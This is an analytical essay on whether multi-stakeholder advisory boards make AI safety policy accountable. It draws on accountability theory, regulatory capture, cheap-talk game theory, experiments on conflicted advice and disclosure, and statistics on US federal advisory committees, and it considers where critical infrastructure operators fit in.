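# Can multi-stakeholder advisory boards make AI safety policy accountable, and where do critical infrastructure operators fit in?

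## What advisory boards, accountability and critical infrastructure are

An advisory board is a group of outsiders whom a government appoints to give advice that it is free to ignore. Many boards that advise on artificial intelligence (AI) are multi-stakeholder, meaning their members come from several affected groups, usually industry, civil society, universities and government. In October 2026 a White House task force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on AI risk, including risk to critical infrastructure such as power and water systems (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Almost all of the council's first thirteen members were current or former chief executives of technology companies, and one was a university scientist (Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026).

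Such boards might make AI policy more accountable to the public, because informed outsiders can press officials and companies to explain their decisions. They might also give the companies private access to the people who write the policy. The balance between these effects may shift when operators of power lines, waterworks and hospitals also have seats.

### What an advisory board can and cannot do

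Members of an advisory board can inform officials, recommend a course of action and, where the rules or the officials allow it, publish their views. They cannot decide policy. They also generally cannot compel anyone, so a company that declines to give a board its test results has usually broken no law. The government also generally decides when a board meets. AIP's *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026) announced the science council's first meeting for that week, but the administration then cancelled it, as Sunil reported in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (2026).

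Publication is probably the most important of these modest powers. An official can drop a private recommendation without anyone noticing, but if the recommendation is public, journalists and legislators can at least ask why.

Governments still keep creating advisory boards, partly for expertise and partly for legitimacy. American presidents have had science advisory committees since Franklin D. Roosevelt set one up in 1933, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). Officials who regulate AI rely heavily on technical knowledge that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. A policy is also easier to defend when people with different interests helped shape it. When the Trump administration relaunched the science council,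 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) promised members from industry, academia and government, and "evidence-based recommendations".

A third motive is buy-in, which matters more when the government has little legal force behind it. A government that relies on pledges needs the people making them to feel some ownership of the result. For example, President Trump called the accord he signed with AI company leaders in September 2026 "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

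Officials can also use a board to postpone answering a hard question while looking busy. Stan reports that the White House task force has 120 days for its work and that its first meeting, which produced the commission to the science council, included no discussion of new laws or rules. The government could be stalling or trying to learn something before it acts, and only how it later uses the report can show which.

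These motives call for different boards. A government seeking expertise would want engineers who know how a model fails. One seeking buy-in would want chief executives, who can commit their companies, and one seeking legitimacy would want to include critics. A single board rarely serves all of these purposes well, so it helps to ask which purpose a particular board's membership fits.

### Accountability and its parts

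In everyday speech, "accountable" is often just praise for an official who seems open and responsible. Scholars of public administration also use the word in a narrower sense that, unlike the everyday one, can be tested with evidence. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

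The actor may be a person or an agency, as Bovens (2005) notes, and the forum may be a specific body or the general public. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* breaks the relationship into three steps: the actor gives information and reasons, a debate may follow in which the forum questions and judges, and the actor may then face good or bad consequences. It also quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts building a capacity to sanction as part of accountability. Advisory boards look weakest here because they usually can't impose sanctions themselves, but they can give their findings to someone who can, such as a legislature, a court, a regulator or a large customer.

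Suppose an AI developer supplies a model that a grid company uses to forecast demand, and the forecasts fail during a heatwave. All the parts of accountability are present if a board asks the developer what went wrong, presses it on the gaps in its answer and publishes a finding that the testing was inadequate, and a regulator then restricts the product. If the developer only presents its safety programme to the board and the members thank it, the developer has provided information but faced no questioning, judgement or consequences.

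Accountability also differs from consultation, which is the purpose of most advisory boards. Consultation means gathering opinions before a decision is made, while accountability means examining what somebody did, or a decision and the reasons for it. A board that only discusses future policy may improve that policy a good deal, but to hold anybody to account it has to ask later what became of its advice, or how the companies behaved.

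People who argue about these boards often confuse whether a board makes the government or the companies answerable with whether the board itself is answerable. A board can do either without the other. It could publish the minutes of every meeting and every member's shareholdings, yet never ask a company a difficult question. If it instead questioned companies fiercely but in private, outsiders could not check whether it had been lenient with its friends. The checklist below covers Bovens's parts one by one, with separate questions for each relationship.

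| Part | When the board examines a government or company | When someone examines the board |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whose conduct does the board look into? | Who answers for the board's advice? |
| Forum | Does the board judge, or does it supply facts to another body that judges? | Who examines the board: the appointing official, the legislature, a court, the public? |
| Explanation | Must the actor give the board information and reasons? | Must the board publish its meetings, reports and members' interests? |
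| Questioning | Can members press for more than the actor offers? | Can outsiders question members or contest the choice of them? |
| Judgement | Does the board say whether the conduct was acceptable, and by what standard? | Does anyone assess whether the advice was sound and balanced? |
| Consequences | What follows a bad finding, and who imposes it? | Can anyone remove members, reject the advice or close the board? |

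Each row needs both a rule and an example of the rule being applied, because a "yes" in practice counts for more than a "yes" on paper. The last row needs particular care. If only the official they advise can dismiss the members, the board is answerable to the government, which may make it less willing to question the government on the public's behalf.

An AI developer's executive who sits on a board that examines AI developers is part of both the forum and the actor. The science council's commission is an example, since one of the three areas Gold lists is "model control and accountability", and the council's members include the head of Meta, which builds such models. The board's advice can still be good, but the questioning has to come from other members, so the choice of those members matters a great deal.

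### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

The standard worry about industry seats is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers public policy away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*).

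The usual explanation of how this happens comes from Mancur Olson's 1965 work on collective action, which Dickinson also draws on. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million in total to five firms and costs 100 million households one dollar each. Each firm gains $20 million on average, which is reason enough to send someone to the hearing, but no household loses enough to make writing a letter worthwhile. The rule can therefore pass even if it does the public no good. The problem is worse when agencies lack knowledge and staff, because they turn to the regulated industry for guidance.

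Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, to the disadvantage of smaller rivals, and concludes that legislatures should seldom write laws for particular technologies. In contrast, Yew and Judge, whose argument Tran and colleagues summarise, argue that technical claims about AI safety can divert oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. On these accounts, either a strict licensing regime or a weak code of conduct could result from capture, so the strictness of a policy does not show whether capture has occurred.

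Capture can also happen without lobbying in the ordinary sense. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes "information capture", in which well-resourced participants submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else in the process. An AI board could equally have too little information, since developers hold most of the data about their own models and choose what to share. Even honest members with no stake in the industry would still be relying on the industry's account. Tran and colleagues borrow a useful distinction from science policy. An "issue advocate" brings evidence that narrows the choice towards a favoured policy, while an "honest broker" brings evidence that widens the range of options. Representative members, who speak for an organisation or interest, will tend towards advocacy, which is not improper as long as everyone knows it but does harm when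 a board presents it as independent judgement.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not prove capture, a point that Tran and colleagues take up. The industry may want what the public interest also requires, as when a power company and its customers both want a reliable electricity supply. Or the officials may have held the view first. A government that already favours light regulation will tend to appoint executives who favour it too, and it might have regulated lightly without the board.

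Proof therefore needs three more things: an account of what the public interest required, stated openly enough for others to dispute it; a shift in policy away from that and towards what the industry wanted; and industry action that plausibly caused the shift. The last is the hardest to find, and a mention in an official document is not enough to establish it. Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text, according to Tran and colleagues. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

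This standard is demanding, and failing to meet it does not rule out capture. Influence that keeps a proposal off the agenda leaves researchers very little evidence. Weaker claims can still be made, and they are often sufficient. A membership list can prove that an industry had access that others lacked. Showing that this access changed a decision requires evidence about the decision, and showing capture also requires evidence about the public interest.

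### Critical infrastructure and the people who run it

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would severely harm security, the economy or public health, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and transport. A 2024 US presidential memorandum divided it into sixteen sectors and assigned each to one or more federal agencies, called sector risk management agencies, which work with the sector on its security.

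An operator is an organisation that owns or runs some of this infrastructure. In the United States, investor-owned companies deliver most of the electricity, local governments run most of the large water systems, and hospitals may be public, charitable or commercial. Operators range from utilities with millions of customers to town water departments with a few staff, and someone from a large utility will not necessarily know what problems a small department faces.

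An AI developer builds and supplies AI models, which can affect an infrastructure operator in two ways. First, the operator may buy AI, perhaps without dealing with the developer. For example, a water utility's contractor might sell it a scheduling tool built on a developer's model and connect the tool to the utility's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. If the tool errs and the pressure drops, the utility's engineers have to work through the night to fix it, and the utility answers to its customers. The developer might lose a small contract, or never hear about it. Second, an attacker may use a model to find a way into the same control system, and the utility would suffer the outage even if it had never bought any AI.

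Developers and operators therefore have different interests. A developer earns money when people adopt its models, and competition gives it reason to release them quickly. An operator wants early warning of dangerous capabilities, tests on the old equipment it uses, time to repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and contracts that leave the supplier liable for defects. A board with developers but no operators could discuss the risk to infrastructure without hearing from anyone who would have to restore service after a failure.

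Operators do not necessarily speak for the public. Security costs money, and an operator may resist a requirement that its customers would welcome. It also has reasons, some of them good, to keep its weaknesses secret, and it has an incentive to blame suppliers for its own neglect. Power companies that sell electricity to data centres gain from the growth of AI. Some companies are both developers and operators. A firm that develops models may also run cloud services that banks and hospitals depend on, and a bank may build its own models. Operators on a board can question developers, and they bring knowledge and a partly opposed interest. However, they are not neutral, and they owe explanations themselves.

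### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models of advice, and laboratory experiments that put people in the modelled situations, can test whether bringing opposed interests together draws out the truth under stated assumptions. They can't show whether real boards meet those assumptions. Statistics on older committees in other fields cover many real decisions, so they can show whether members' advice correlates with their interests. However, Carpenter's warning that governments choose the members, and may choose people who already agree, applies fully to these statistics.

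Researchers can use charters and membership lists to answer the formal questions on the checklist, such as who sits on a board and what it must publish. To learn who spoke and whom the officials heeded, they need interviews and internal documents. These also provide the closest evidence of the industry's intentions, which are the hardest part of capture to prove. However, interviewees have reputations to protect, and companies seldom release their most revealing papers. Case reports let researchers trace one board from its appointment to the policy that followed and any consequences. A single case can disprove a sweeping claim about boards but can't establish a success rate.

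Risk assessments and incident records can show whether operators know things about AI and infrastructure that developers and officials do not. If they don't, the only argument for giving them seats is that they have interests at stake. The closest evidence to a direct test of operator seats is the record of the councils through which the US government has long consulted operators, although those councils developed to address physical and computer security, before advanced AI was a concern.

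## Formal models and laboratory experiments on advice from interested parties

A board can question a company usefully only if someone in the room describes the facts truthfully, and most members of an AI advisory board have a reason to slant their account. Economists have studied this problem for more than forty years under the name "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the listener cannot check. Their models are highly simplified, but they show exactly how much an official can learn from one interested adviser and when a second is worth having. Experimenters have since put paid volunteers in similar situations.

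### One interested adviser

Most of this work builds on the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose an official must decide how freely a developer may sell a new AI model to power companies. The decision is a number y from 0 (no sales) to 1 (no restrictions). The best decision for the public, θ, depends on how safe the AI model is. The developer knows θ, but the official knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The official's loss is (y − θ)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The developer's loss is (y − θ − b)², so it always wants a decision that is b higher than the best one for the public. The official knows b. The developer sends a message, which can be true or false without directly affecting its loss, and the official then decides.

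Exact reports don't stay informative in this setting. If b = 0.1 and the official believed a report of 0.42, a developer whose true figure was 0.32 would also report 0.42 to get the decision it wants. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and the reports would soon become uninformative. Vague reports can avoid this problem because a developer that wants to exaggerate must move up a whole category, which may lead to a higher decision than it wants. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone), the adviser in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

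The length of the intervals follows from a short calculation. An official who learns only the interval does best to choose its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the developer must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so the decision it wants, the boundary plus b, must lie exactly halfway between them. This works only if each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, and this sum must equal 1. Since L must be greater than zero, N different messages are possible only if

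2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the developer can send at most two. L is then 0.3. The developer can report "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the official responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those decisions, as required. Without advice, the official would choose 0.5, and the variance (the average squared error) would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With advice, it falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

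| Developer's bias b | Most messages possible | Variance left | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | none |

Once b reaches 0.25, the adviser cannot credibly send even two distinct messages, so the official learns nothing by asking. At every value of b, there is also an equilibrium in which the adviser talks at random and the official ignores the advice, so the table gives the best case. Nobody has measured b for a real company, but the pattern is useful: the official can still learn a good deal from an adviser with a modest conflict of interest, and nothing from one with a larger conflict.

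In this example, a warning from the developer is also more informative than a reassurance, because "below 0.3" covers a much narrower range than "above 0.3". The developer gains nothing on average from its freedom to mislead. The official's decisions are right on average, so the developer's average loss is 0.01 from its own bias plus 0.031 from the official's remaining uncertainty. If it could prove what it knew, it would lose only the 0.01. Both sides would therefore be better off if someone could check the claims, which is a reason to give a board test results as well as presentations.

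### A second adviser

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, add a second adviser who also knows θ and have the two speak in turn. They found that consulting both is never better than consulting one when both want to push the decision in the same direction, but always helps when their biases are opposed. The official never learns everything from one round of advice, but can from a longer debate that allows rebuttal. By this reasoning, a second AI developer adds nothing to the first's advice about how freely developers may sell, while a critic does, especially if the chair lets each side answer the other.

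The result about similar advisers depends on their speaking in turn. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) considers advisers who report separately and at the same time. An official who consults two developers this way can believe whichever one gives the lower figure. Neither developer gains by exaggerating alone, because the official will follow the other's figure, and neither wants to go below the truth. But this arrangement fails if the advisers make honest mistakes, however rarely. Two developers who talk beforehand can also agree to exaggerate together at no risk to either, and members of the same trade association do talk beforehand. Separate written answers would make coordination a little harder, but I would not rely on them.

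### Several issues at once

Real policies have more than one part, and this changes the result. Battaglini's example is the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act. The political scientist David Austen-Smith observed that supporters of tighter emission rules presented extensive evidence on health and almost ignored the economy, while opponents argued almost entirely about jobs in the car industry. Congress learned a good deal from both sides, even though neither was neutral.

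Suppose that an official must settle two issues, and that each adviser agrees with the official on one of them and has a bias on the other. The official can learn the truth about both by believing each adviser only on the issue where they agree, because an adviser whose words affect only that issue has no reason to lie about it. Battaglini (2002) proved that such an arrangement is almost always possible with several advisers and several issues, even if the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. The official may have to redefine the issues, so that each is a different mixture of cost and safety. With two advisers and two issues, the main condition is that the advisers' biases don't lie along the same line, as they would if both cared about a single left-to-right scale. The official must also know the direction of each bias.

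On a board of developers, operators and civil society groups, the biases might look like this:

| Issue | Developers | Operators | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays when an AI model fails in a control room | Operators should pay more | Developers should pay more | Customers should get compensation, whoever pays |
| New mandates on industry | Fewer | Fewer | More |

This table is inferred from each group's incentives, and individual members will depart from it. If it is roughly right, operators and developers have opposing biases on who pays for a failure, so Krishna and Morgan's result supports giving operators seats. On new mandates, the two groups have similar biases, and only civil society is biased the other way. A board with both suppliers and customers of AI could therefore look balanced but have nobody with a reason to challenge their shared case against regulation.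 Operators might still add useful information there. The model assumes that both advisers know the same facts, but a waterworks engineer, for example, knows things about old pumps that developers don't.

In Battaglini's theory, an official could learn the truth on both issues from developers and operators alone. Suppose that the right policy makes developers bear 50% of losses and sets mandates at 60 on a 100-point scale of strictness. A developer recommends 40% and 50, which are both 10 points too low. An operator recommends 70% and 40, which is 20 points too high on losses and 20 too low on mandates. The average recommendation on mandates is 45, and the official can correct it to 60 by adding 15, half of the 30-point gap between the advisers on losses. The average on losses is 55%, and the official can correct it to 50% by subtracting 5, half of the 10-point gap on mandates. This works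 here because each adviser shades both figures by the same amount, so the gap on one issue reveals the error in the average on the other. The official must also know that the amounts match and in which direction each adviser shades each figure.

### Experiments with several advisers

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested whether people can do this. They put 249 New York University students in groups of three. Two advisers saw a target point on each of two circles and recommended a point on each. The third student, who could not see the targets, then chose a point on each circle, from 129,600 possible combinations. Everyone knew how far and in which direction each adviser wanted to shift the choice, and each player earned more the closer the choice came to that player's own ideal. Students took every role in turn over fifteen rounds and then played five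 more as the decision-maker.

Choices were scored on a scale where 0% means the advice was useless and 100% means a perfect choice. When each adviser was neutral on one circle, decision-makers averaged 77% in the final rounds, and 58 of 240 choices hit the target exactly. The average fell to 39% when the advisers had opposed biases on one circle and the same bias on the other, and it was 56% in an intermediate arrangement. In theory, a perfect result was possible in all three cases.

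The 39% case has the same structure as the example of developers and operators. Advisers mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own interests, much as the theory predicts, though their behavior matched it less closely in the harder cases. Most of the loss came from the decision-makers, who weighed the recommendations sensibly within each circle but ignored what a disagreement on one circle implied about the other. Fifteen rounds of practice in the role, instead of five, made no substantial difference. A ministry with analysts and several months might do better than a student with a few minutes, but it would also have to estimate the advisers' biases, which the experimenters announced.

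Vespa and Wilson suggest that policymakers who control how a debate is framed could steer it towards the easy case. For an AI board, that would mean finding a member with no stake in at least one of the questions, perhaps a university engineer on who should pay for failures, and giving that member's answer more weight on that question.

Other experiments support the idea that biased advisers can be useful. *An experimental analysis of multidimensional cheap talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) used a much simpler setting, with two possible states on each of two issues, and found that two advisers conveyed more information than one. Vespa and Wilson describe the results as close to full revelation in a baseline much like their own easy case. Advisers revealed significantly less when they could send pairs of messages that implied an impossible state, because a decision-maker who receives such a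 pair knows that something is wrong but not which adviser is responsible.

Battaglini, Lai, Lim and Wang (2019), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, had two biased committee members advise a legislature. In some sessions the legislature could choose any policy, as a government can with an advisory board. In others it had to accept a member's proposal or keep the status quo. The members improved the legislature's decisions despite their biases, although they conveyed less information when their biases were more extreme.

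More encouragingly, people in experiments with a single adviser tell the truth more often than the equilibrium predicts, and listeners believe them more readily, as Vespa and Wilson note in their review of earlier work. Some people apparently dislike lying even when they would gain from it. Experiments with student volunteers can't establish whether a company's government affairs director, whose job is to present the company's case, feels the same reluctance.

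### Does it help to disclose a conflict of interest?

The most common remedy for an interested adviser is disclosure. The cheap-talk model assumes that the official knows the adviser's bias, and disclosure provides that knowledge. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure on real people and found that it can leave those who receive it worse off.

Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The experimenters asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to estimate the value of coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, with an adviser's written suggestion in hand. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it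 was too high. Half of the advisers with this conflict of interest worked under a rule requiring its disclosure in large bold type below their suggestion.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
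| Estimator's average pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect listeners to discount the advice, or may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because listeners have had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

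One weakness of the coin study is that even advisers with no conflict undervalued the jars. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth by accident, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up with a less accurate estimate. The difference in estimators' pay between disclosed and undisclosed conflicts also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

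A follow-up in Cain's dissertation addressed some of this. In it, 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, using detailed information about each. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict about $52,000 above. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more when the conflict was disclosed, but still earned over a third less than when it was undisclosed ($0.87 per house against $1.37). Those whose advisers had no conflict earned $1.86.

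Disclosure worked better in later experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build reputations. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, as did Sah when a professional norm put clients first.

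Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell who was lying. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so a suggestion outside it was plainly false. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a bad adviser was always penalized if the listener sought a penalty, a limitation that Church and Kuang acknowledged. Cain and Banker argue that most conflicted advisers sincerely believe what they say and that their bias is hard to prove. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the distinction between obvious lies and sincere bias is useful because it suggests that disclosure works when people can also check the advice.

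Some advice about AI can be checked, while some depends on judgement. If a developer claims that its model passed a certain test, an outside laboratory can repeat the test, so a false claim risks being exposed. Developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a model is "safe enough" for a hospital. A register of members' shareholdings would help people assess the claim about the test but might do little to help them assess the judgement about safety.

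Cain expects disclosure to help experienced repeat players who know how much to discount advice, including managers in government agencies. An official who has dealt with the same companies for ten years may have that experience, but a member of the public who reads the board's report probably doesn't. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can also make people feel pressed to follow advice they distrust, because refusing it would look like an accusation. Cain and Banker call this the burden of disclosure. The pressure falls when people can refuse privately, so officials who receive advice from a chief executive in a meeting may do better to decide later, provided they publish their reasons.

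### Group composition and voting rules

The experiments so far treat advisers as individuals who each send a message. Board members also talk to one another and often have to agree on a text. A member with useful knowledge may hardly get to speak.

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, studied 94 groups of five people that discussed how to redistribute income and then chose a principle. The researchers varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. On the whole, women spoke less than men and had less authority. The gap disappeared in groups with few women when the decision had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women when the majority decided. A likely reason is that a majority can ignore a small minority unless everyone must agree.

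By analogy, one water engineer among twelve technology executives would have more influence under a consensus rule than under a majority vote. The analogy is loose because the experiment concerned gender, and an executive of a large utility may have no trouble being heard. A consensus rule also gives the developers a veto over the text, and the board can end up publishing only what no member objects to. A majority vote with a right to publish dissents would avoid the veto, but the experiment does not show whether a right to dissent helps a minority get heard during the discussion.

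Grouping advisers together may also make them more selfish. Cain notes in a review of research on group behaviour that groups cooperate with each other less than individuals do. Acknowledging that he is extrapolating from other tasks, he suggests that advisers who come to see themselves as a group apart from the people they advise may give more self-interested advice. If so, a board made up mostly of one industry could give worse advice than its members would give separately.

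### What the models and experiments leave out

Most of the models cover a single decision, whereas companies and governments deal with each other for years. A developer that misleads a board about one model may find that officials doubt it about the next, which gives it a reason to be honest that is missing from the basic cheap-talk model. But over a long relationship, officials may also go easy on a company whose cooperation they will need next year, and the company has time to learn which claims they don't check. In the house-price experiment, fixed pairs and two rounds of feedback did not noticeably protect the estimators, though Cain warns that so few rounds prove little.

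Reputation depends on somebody eventually finding out who was right. That happens quickly with house prices, but it may take decades with a rare power grid failure, and even then the people involved will dispute whether the AI model was the cause. The formal models also assume that advisers know the truth, but a developer often does not know how its own AI model will behave when a contractor connects it to a thirty-year-old control system.

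The largest omission from this research is probably that governments choose their advisers. In the basic model, an official learns most from an adviser whose aims are close to the official's own. A minister who appoints like-minded people may therefore want either advice they can trust or simply approval, and we can't tell which from the membership list alone.

In the model, an official who sympathises with industry can make better decisions for the public than a neutral one. Suppose a developer wants a decision 0.15 above the best one for the public. A neutral official gets only a coarse report from the developer, and the average squared error of the decision is about 0.043. An official who leans 0.1 towards the developer is only 0.05 away from it and gets a finer report, which reduces the error to about 0.026, including the error the lean itself adds. This advantage disappears when the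 lean is large; beyond about 0.29, the lean alone does the public more harm than having no advice at all. The advantage also depends on the developer knowing exactly how safe its AI model is. Closeness between officials and an industry can therefore improve the information behind a decision while biasing the decision itself. Researchers using statistics on real committees have to separate these effects where governments have picked sympathetic advisers.

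## Statistical studies of advisory committees in other fields

AI advisory boards are too few and too new to study statistically, but other fields have many older committees. The US government had 1,021 advisory committees in fiscal year 2023, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) report in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. It keeps a public database of their members, meetings and costs. Almost nobody has measured whether committees' advice was right, but researchers have used such records to study whom officials appoint and when they call meetings. For drug approvals, they have also compared the advice with the decision that followed.

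### Whom officials appoint

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which governs most of these committees, requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". In *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, Feinstein and Hemel (2020) tested whether governments follow this rule. They randomly selected 2,500 of the 334,248 people who served between fiscal years 1997 and 2017, which covered four administrations, and looked each person up in a database of political donations. The database scores donors from about −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative), and people who give to the same candidates get similar scores. Of the 2,500 members, 1,081 had made enough donations to have a score.

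The most common position among members flipped from liberal to conservative when George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton, and back again when Barack Obama succeeded Bush. On average, new appointees scored 0.61 points further to the right under a president with Bush's views than under one with Obama's. That is about the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. The views of Congress had no clear effect, even on committees that Congress had created. Feinstein and Hemel found the same pattern when they separately examined nine committees on the environment, finance and tax.

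The main weakness is that 57% of the members in the sample had no score. Feinstein and Hemel accept that these members may be less partisan than the donors, though they doubt it. The share of donors also varied widely, from 22% of advisers to the Department of Transportation to 71% of advisers to the securities regulator. Some of the shift may also come from advisers' own choices, since people are probably more willing to serve a president they like.

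An adviser's party is also a poor guide to their interest in a particular policy. Executives of two rival AI developers could give to opposite parties and still agree that regulation should be light. A board could therefore pass a test of partisan balance and still be one-sided on the only subject it discusses. The donation data show that officials have a lot of freedom under the balance rule, but they don't show that industry gained from that freedom.

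### When officials consult committees

Feinstein and Hemel also studied when departments make the most use of policy advisory committees. For each of sixteen cabinet-level departments, they used estimates of senior civil servants' political views from a 2007–2008 survey. The table gives their estimates of how committee activity under a Republican president differed from activity under a Democratic one.

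| Policy committees, per department per year | Departments with liberal staff | Departments with conservative staff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New committees | 0.33 more | 0.09 fewer (may be chance) | 1.4 |
| Meetings | 14.4 more | 6.8 fewer | 24.1 |
| Spending | No clear difference | About $590,000 less | $1.8 million |

The clearest result is that departments met their advisers much more often when the president's appointees and the career staff were politically at odds. The spending result is weaker because its regression estimate was not statistically significant. Feinstein and Hemel also tested whether agencies turned to committees after public criticism, or when budgets were tight and regulatory work was heavy, and found no consistent link.

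Their explanation is that political appointees use committees as a counterweight to civil servants they don't trust. A committee can give an appointee information that hasn't passed through the department's staff, help justify a decision already made, or supply a ready-made policy. In 2015, for example, the US Transportation Security Administration adopted 26 of 28 recommendations from its aviation committee. The cheap-talk model fits this account because in it an official learns most from an adviser with similar aims. However, the evidence is a correlation across sixteen departments, and it relies on one survey to describe civil servants over 21 years.

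If the explanation is right, a committee may serve the agency head who appoints it more than it checks them. Agency heads can usually dismiss members or let the committee lapse, so members who want to stay have a reason to be agreeable. The committee can also weaken an existing check by giving the agency head a respectable alternative to the agency's own experts. Suppose a regulator's engineers want strict testing of AI in power stations and the minister does not. A board of AI developers would help that minister even if none of its members lobbied.

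Feinstein and Hemel also see an advantage in this. Voters choose the president, so committees that follow the president make agencies more responsive to elections. This is a form of accountability, but voters are holding the government to account, and the board is only a tool of that government.

Appointees do not always get what they want. In two of Feinstein and Hemel's four case studies, on women in the military and on childhood lead poisoning, a committee helped appointees prevail over career staff. In another, on immigration centres that held families, staff thwarted the committee's attempts to reform them. Advisers may also side with the staff. Christine Todd Whitman, Bush's first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, asked a committee to review a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water. The committee confirmed the career staff's findings, and Whitman adopted the limit.

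### Expertise and congressional oversight

Some committees probably exist because governments need experts, which is the reason governments usually give. In a working paper, *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control*, Doherty (2013) counted the technical committees that agency heads created between 2001 and 2011. Agencies with a larger share of professional and technical staff generally created more of them. Three measures of political distance between appointees and staff had no consistent effect. There were only about eleven new technical committees a year across the government, and Doherty left out defence and foreign policy agencies. A large technical staff is also an imperfect sign that an agency lacks expertise, since it might equally mean the agency has plenty.

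These findings are compatible with Feinstein and Hemel's, whose results on meetings and spending cover only policy committees. Officials may recruit technical panels to inform them and policy boards to support an agenda. A board of chief executives advising on national AI policy looks more like a policy committee, while a panel of engineers reviewing test methods for control-room software looks more like a technical one.

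Steven Balla and John Wright, in *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* (2001), instead treated committees as a tool of congressional oversight. One version of this idea compares committees to fire alarms. Legislators cannot watch every agency all the time, but interest groups with committee seats will notice and complain when an agency strays.

Feinstein and Hemel's results count against the idea that advisory committees help Congress oversee agencies. Judging by their donations, members did not share the politics of Congress, and committees were no busier when the president and Congress were at odds. But a member can warn a legislator without sharing their politics. A water utility's representative who learns of an unworkable rule will presumably call whichever legislator might help. The donation data can't rule out this kind of oversight. It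 is one of the better arguments for giving operators seats on AI boards, but it works only if members are free to talk about what they hear.

### Closed meetings, balance and independence

Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, looked for signs of improper influence by comparing which committees had interest groups as members, who had authorised them and how often they met in private. Committees created jointly by Congress and agencies showed the strongest signs, especially some in the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce. Karty warned that the pattern might be limited to the previous six years, when the number of closed meetings had tripled. The findings are also only correlations, which can't prove that interest groups had captured the committees.

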